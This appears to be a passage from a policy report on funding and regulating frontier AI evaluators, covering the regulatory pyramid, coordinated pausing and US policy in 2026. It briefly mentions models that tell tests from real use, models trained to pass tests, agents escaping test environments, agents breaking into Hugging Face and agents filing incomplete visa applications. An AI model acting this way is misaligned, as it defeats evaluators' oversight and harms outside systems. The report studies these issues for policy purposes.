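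A flat budget can also amount to a cut when the work grows. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish CAISI permanently by law, thinks it will need closer to $100 million a year, but his bill provides $20 million. He proposed raising this to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The bill had bipartisan support in committee, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI needed more resources. It will have to compete for them, because Kratsios also expects total federal research funding to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

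Obernolte argues for a statute because he considers it "unhealthy" for each administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish or redirect, but it would not guarantee funding, because Congress decides each year how much to spend.

In Britain, alarm about AI seems to have helped AISI get more public money. The government announced its extra £120 million for the institute on 24 October 2026, two days after governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the announcement to growing concern about such threats, although officials had presumably planned it earlier. Funding that arrives after a scare may be harder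 to defend after a few years without one, even if the institute's work is partly the reason.

Public institutes also depend somewhat on industry. OpenAI lobbied to preserve and strengthen CAISI, and an institute that relies on developers to defend its budget has a reason not to antagonise them.

An evaluator can reduce the danger by having several funders. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. An evaluator with one funder has a 10% chance of losing all its income. With four equal funders who decide independently, it has about a 5% chance of losing half or more of its income, though a 34% chance of losing at least a quarter. The advantage shrinks if the funders tend to leave together, as companies might in a recession or allied governments might after a diplomatic dispute.

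SEMATECH's members and the government reportedly had an implicit agreement that federal money would end after ten years if the consortium succeeded. In 1994, SEMATECH announced that it would do without the subsidy after fiscal year 1997. That worked for companies with a commercial reason to continue, but AI developers have less reason to keep paying for tests that might delay their own products.

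### How strong is the evidence?

Only the effect on independence has support from a randomised trial. The SEMATECH estimate is weaker causal evidence because companies chose whether to join. Both results apply to AI only by analogy. The evidence on agendas and survival consists of a few case histories, which document what governments did to their institutes but not how the same institutes would have fared with private money.

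A trial with AI evaluators would be possible but small. Suppose developers submitted 20 models in a year, and a coin toss decided whether the developer or a central fund chose and paid each evaluator. If false reassurance were as common as in Gujarat, about three of ten reports would be false when the developer chose the evaluator, and about one of ten when the fund did. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the organisers would need several years of results or many separate tests of each model. They could start by having a second team recheck a random sample of existing evaluations, which would at least show how often the first team gets it wrong.

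## How do governments choose their level of involvement?

Besides funding, a government must decide whether to persuade developers, work alongside them or compel them, and when to change its approach. Regulators in other industries faced this problem long before AI, and their experience led to a well-known rule of thumb.

### The regulatory pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the regulatory pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). An inspector starts at the base by persuading a company to fix a problem. If that fails, the inspector sends a formal warning, then seeks a fine, then a criminal prosecution, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the inspector moves back down. The base is widest because most cases should end there.

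Persuasion comes first because it takes few resources, and because companies that want to comply may become resentful if an inspector treats them as criminals. It also works better when the inspector can impose severe penalties if it fails. A government with no legal powers over frontier models has no penalties to escalate to, so it can only repeat its advice.

A hypothetical regulator of 100 factories illustrates why the approach suits ordinary regulation. Persuasion costs 1 per factory each year, and strict enforcement costs 5. Eighty factories respond to persuasion. The other 20 each cause 10 of harm in the first year, so the regulator switches them to strict enforcement in the second. The first year costs 300 (100 for persuasion and 200 in harm), and each later year costs 180. Strict enforcement everywhere would cost 500 every year.

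Suppose one of five AI developers ignores persuasion and has a 10% chance of causing 10,000 of harm in the first year. Persuading first costs 5 plus an expected harm of 1,000, while strict enforcement costs 25 if it works. After a disaster, there may also be no second year in which tougher enforcement could make up for the mistake. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black raised this objection in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), arguing that a regulator controlling catastrophic risks may have to start near the strictest level of enforcement.

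The pyramid also relies on repetition. A factory inspector learns from hundreds of visits which companies take advice, but a government dealing with five developers and a disaster that has never happened has much less to learn from. It can keep some of the pyramid's advantages by escalating after warning signs instead of after harm. For example, it could order an inspection if an agent escapes from a test environment. The European Commission can already respond to such incidents with escalating measures, from requesting documents to having a model withdrawn, but only if it learns about them.

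### Seven criteria

The pyramid tells officials when to escalate but not where to start. Comparing a law with a voluntary scheme helps with that. Let *H* be the harm a disaster would do, and *g* the amount by which the law cuts the yearly chance of one. Let *E* be the extra yearly cost of complying with the law and enforcing it, *m* the chance that the rule is mistaken, and *M* the yearly cost of a mistaken rule. The law is worth having if

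*gH* > *E* + *mM*

Seven features of a problem determine these terms.

| Criterion | Term it affects | The case for a law is stronger when |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | *H* | The harm would be vast and permanent |
| Incentive to defect | *g* | Developers gain a lot by breaking a voluntary promise |
| Number of developers | *g* | A voluntary scheme has many developers to keep on board |
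| Observability of breaches | *g* | Officials can detect violations |
| State expertise | *g* and *m* | Officials can judge what they find |
| Maturity of safety knowledge | *m* | Reliable tests exist |
| Cost of a mistaken rule | *M* | A bad rule does little damage or is easy to correct |

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a law would cut its yearly chance by 0.4 percentage points, a benefit worth $4 billion a year. Compliance and enforcement cost $1 billion. A mistaken rule would cost $10 billion, and a 20% chance of a mistake adds $2 billion, so the total cost is $3 billion and the law is worth having. If the science is so immature that the chance of a mistake is 50%, the total rises to $6 billion and the law is not worth having. But a law that expires quickly might limit the cost of a mistake to $4 billion, which would bring the total back down to $3 billion and make the law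 worth having.

If officials can detect so few breaches that the law cuts the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the law fails in all three cases. Governments therefore have reason to build up inspection before or while relying on a law.

Nobody knows the real values, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The first mistake is easier to correct, at least in principle, because a legislature can repeal a bad law but cannot undo a catastrophe.

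A small group of developers is easier to coordinate without a law. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of keeping a voluntary promise, the chance that all of them keep it is 77% in a group of five but only 36% in a group of 20. However, a small group can also collude more easily, and one defector may control a fifth of the industry's most advanced models.

Governments with weak expertise can still get involved, since officials can learn by working as partners. A government can also take different roles for different risks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), co-led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, recommends rapid containment for frequent harms that spread quickly, and long-term monitoring for effects that build up slowly. For widespread harms that would be hard to reverse, it recommends testing before deployment, thresholds set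 in advance, and a way to shut the system down.

### Applying the criteria to coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that all frontier developers should stop certain work whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to develop a biological weapon.
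2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed, and improves both the model and its safeguards.
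5. Developers resume work only once they reach a safety threshold, which may be more demanding than the one that triggered the pause.

Unlike a general moratorium, this pause begins only when a test finds a dangerous capability. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous the capability has to be and how alike two models must be to count as similar. Developers would probably argue about both, because pauses could be common. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of failing a test in a given year, the chance of at least one pause is 41%. A developer whose own models always pass would still have a 34% chance of having to stop because of a rival. That gives it a reason to share safety research with rivals, but also to dispute their test results.

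The scheme comes in four versions, which need different amounts of government help. To compare the public share, assume that outside evaluators cost $40 million a year and the developers' own staff time costs $10 million. (These figures are invented and leave out revenue lost during a pause.)

| Version | How it works | Government role | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers publish test results and face public pressure to pause | Endorsing, if officials add to the pressure | 0% |
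| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract and enforce it against each other | Facilitating, through antitrust protection | About 0% |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor tests everyone's models and decides when work can resume | Partnering if a public institute is the auditor; facilitating if government supports a private one | 80% if the institute pays for all outside testing |
| Required pausing | The law requires tests and pauses, and a regulator decides when work can resume | Mandating | 17% if taxpayers fund a $10 million regulator; 0% if a levy does |

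Voluntary pausing suits harms that are serious but recoverable, when nobody yet knows where the thresholds should be. It relies on public pressure, and public expectations can change faster than a contract or a statute. But a developer has the strongest reason to ignore that pressure when it is about to release a very profitable model. Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions of pausing.

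A pausing agreement works best among a few developers that can observe each other and mainly fear falling behind. There are few frontier developers, but they train their models in private. A developer may also choose to break the contract and pay the penalty if, for example, the penalty is $1 billion and a six-month lead is worth $5 billion. This kind of agreement needs legal permission more than public money.

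A mutual auditor helps when developers can't see each other's breaches and the science is still changing, because it has access to every model and can revise its tests without a new law. Alaga and Schuett consider this arrangement close to the best compromise between what society needs and what developers would accept. In 2023 they thought only ARC Evals, now METR, could do the job. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but to act as a mutual auditor it would need each company's permission to warn the other and the authority to decide when both could resume after a pause. The government might not have to pay anything if developers funded the tests through something like the proposed AI Assessment Fund.

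Governments have the strongest case for requiring a pause when the harm would be irreversible and developers are strongly tempted to defect. They also need tests that officials can trust, and those are getting harder to produce. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. Developers might also train models to pass the tests, or release a different version from the one the auditor examined.

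For frontier AI, the criteria seem to favour some legal compulsion, because the harm could be severe and developers have an incentive to defect. But tests are immature and governments have limited expertise, so the criteria also seem to favour an auditor that can change its methods. A law could combine the two by requiring developers to pause after failing any of a few well-understood tests and to report all other failures to a mutual auditor, which would decide how to respond.

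No version should need public money to replace developers' lost revenue during a pause, because each developer loses much less revenue in a shared pause than it would by pausing alone. Compensation would also weaken developers' incentive to make their models pass.

Some objections apply to every version. A leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and a trailing one could do so to catch up. Developers might also keep improving their methods on small models during a pause and make a sudden jump afterwards.

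Alaga and Schuett also thought the concern that Chinese companies would catch up was overblown. They argued that pauses would be short, that American export controls limited China's access to chips, and that Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models because they feared their own government. The last reason is no longer convincing. CAISI now wants money to analyse advanced Chinese models, so American officials evidently take them seriously.

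### Why governments have chosen differently

Gond, Kang and Moon compared Western Europe and East Asia and found that a country's existing relationship between business and the state shapes how its government promotes corporate social responsibility. AI policy since 2023 partly fits this finding.

| Jurisdiction | Main role towards frontier developers | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Facilitating and partnering federally; mandating in some states | Executive orders, voluntary agreements, state laws |
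| Britain | Partnering | Voluntary testing by AISI |
| European Union | Mandating, with a voluntary code | AI Act |
| China | Mandating for services offered to the public | Administrative rules |

A government's level of involvement depends partly on its legal tradition. The EU has long regulated product safety across its single market, and it based the AI Act on that approach. Britain's 2023 white paper instead asked existing regulators to apply common principles without a new statute. In China, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued interim rules on generative AI in 2023. Companies must complete a security assessment before they offer the public a service that could influence public opinion. The rules don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

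American presidents can act quickly by executive order, but their successors can revoke those orders just as quickly. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI when he returned to office, then took more than 16 months to issue a fuller one, according to the Associated Press article *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026). States have partly made up for the lack of federal action. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

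Governments with AI companies to protect tend to prefer lighter rules. In November 2023 France and Germany, home to the developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha, joined Italy in arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models underlying AI products. The final version of the EU's AI Act kept binding rules. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 the EU postponed the separate duties for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months. Most frontier developers are American, so the United States has more to lose from rules that slow them down, but it also has the most power to make such rules work.

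Trump's main stated reason for rejecting regulation is competition with China. Tanner and colleagues cite a United Nations panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. This five-to-one lead could mean that the United States has room for a short pause, or that it has a valuable lead to protect. Competition doesn't necessarily lead to light regulation, since China is in the same race and requires approval steps that the United States does not, although its rules deal more with content than with catastrophic risk. China is also promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had agreed to establish as of July 2026, so both China and the United States may want to write the rules that others follow.

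**State capacity.** Britain spends several times as much on AISI as the United States spends on CAISI, which helps explain why Britain can be a useful partner without a frontier AI law. Most governments find it easier to create institutions than to check what models do. The World Internet Conference assessed public information on 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

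Governments responded to the incidents of 2026 with tools they already had. The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions that the companies were legally required to answer. Britain gave AISI more money and set up a unit to investigate rogue agents. The American government negotiated voluntary commitments. In China, the clearest related document comes from the World Internet Conference. It calls for coordinated incident reporting but is not a government statement.

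A country's political system is a better guide to which tools its government can use than to when it uses them. The United States introduced reporting duties, repealed them, and then asked for early access to models in less than three years under the same constitution.

### The United States from July to December 2026

American policy had started to change before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing a model. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called the order a sharp change of position, although it explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. Two days later, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on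 a House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. They introduced the resulting FRONTIER Act on 23 July, after the attack, but the attack cannot have been the original reason for the bill because work on it had begun well before.

The attack influenced the companies, since Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for slowing down, but it did not persuade the president. Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026) reports that by 14 September he had rejected calls for safety regulation three times in three days. His reasons, quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), were that "whoever wins AI wins", that critics were raising things that wouldn't happen, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He also said that "we can put guardrails", so he did not rule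 them out completely.

Trump's other motives can only be inferred. The Associated Press reported that share prices slipped at the prospect of slower investment in AI, and that AI had become a political liability before November's elections. He therefore had reason to reject a slowdown but also to do something about voters' worries, though he cited neither the market nor the voters as his reason.

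Trump signed the Accord fifteen days later. A voluntary agreement suits his preference for letting companies police themselves. No public statement establishes that the Hugging Face attack changed his mind. He may have wanted to answer voters' concerns without accepting the slowdown he had just rejected, which would explain the timing, but this too is a guess. The Accord could still affect companies that did not sign it. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct.

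Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. He said it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that, under its charter, the task force will consider whether to legally require labs to report breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. The charter also calls for advice on the dangers of excessive regulation.

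On 17 October, Clayton cited a case involving Anthropic as an example of why the task force was considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. This is the best-documented link between an incident and a possible mandate. The applications seem to have done much less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but they affected the government's own systems, which may have made the problem harder to leave to the companies.

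The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Lau and colleagues report. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two subjects, so the poll doesn't show how many voters were thinking of frontier safety and how many of electricity bills.

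Trahan then revised the FRONTIER Act. Her outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Politico, cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte and add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. The Democrats' victory probably made that easier, though Trump can still veto a bill. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, overriding a veto would take about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

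By 4 December there was no consensus on what a law should contain. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists proposals for safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch". It also reports that urgency grew after congressional hearings about the Nvidia chief executive's affair with a suspected Chinese spy. The scandal concerned espionage and chip exports, but Senator Elizabeth Warren used it to argue that technology executives cannot police themselves.

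### The case for restraint

A badly designed law could make a disaster more likely by slowing careful American developers enough for a less careful foreign rival to overtake them. In that case, *g* in the inequality is negative, and no amount of potential harm can justify the law. Trump mostly describes the race with China in terms of economic and military power, but this argument should also worry people whose only concern is safety. It depends on how much the law would slow American companies and how careful their rivals would be, and nobody has measured either.

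Advocates of restraint also doubt the warnings. Townhall, a conservative opinion site, notes that Amodei predicted large job losses within five years, and argues that AI has instead created about a million American jobs. The five years are not over, and a poor forecast about jobs would be weak evidence about whether agents can escape from a test. But companies gain attention and influence from alarming predictions, so it is sensible to ask for evidence beyond their word.

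According to Townhall, the G20 countries agreed in August to the non-binding Carolina Principles, which urge governments to rely on existing laws where possible and to save new rules for novel, demonstrated harms. This approach makes governments less likely to write rules for problems that never appear. Like the pyramid, it works well when the first harms are small enough to learn from, but it works poorly when the first harm could be irreversible.

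Cost also matters. CCIA, an industry association, estimates that replacing state AI laws with a national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including some $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate relies on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in estimating the cost of testing a handful of frontier models. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, makes a more modest argument that conflicting definitions and duties are hardest on small companies, which is easier to accept (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

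### The case for early compulsion

Waiting can make regulation harder. Nat Purser of AVERI, the non-profit that campaigns for audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. If she is right, a government that waits for better evidence may become less able to collect it. Hiring inspectors and writing rules also takes time. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, made a similar argument against a three-year ban on state AI regulation, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

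Supporters of early laws also point to the size of the possible harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette, and Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 25%. These are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases. But a government can justify a law without accepting a figure near 25%. In the earlier example, cutting the yearly risk by 0.4 percentage points was enough.

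Calls to slow AI development have some public support. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of Americans said AI had developed too fast. But people who agree on that may want very different laws. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, while a campaign group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development to give Congress time to legislate. Either measure would need a definition that officials could enforce, and an American law would not stop developers elsewhere.

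A government that wanted to compel developers more cautiously would start by requiring incident reports, which are useful even if the worst warnings prove wrong. Incident reporting already has some support on both sides, since Clayton is considering it for an administration that dislikes regulation and Trahan wants to expand it. Giving government the power to stop a model is more divisive. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, while Clayton says he does not want to hold developers back.
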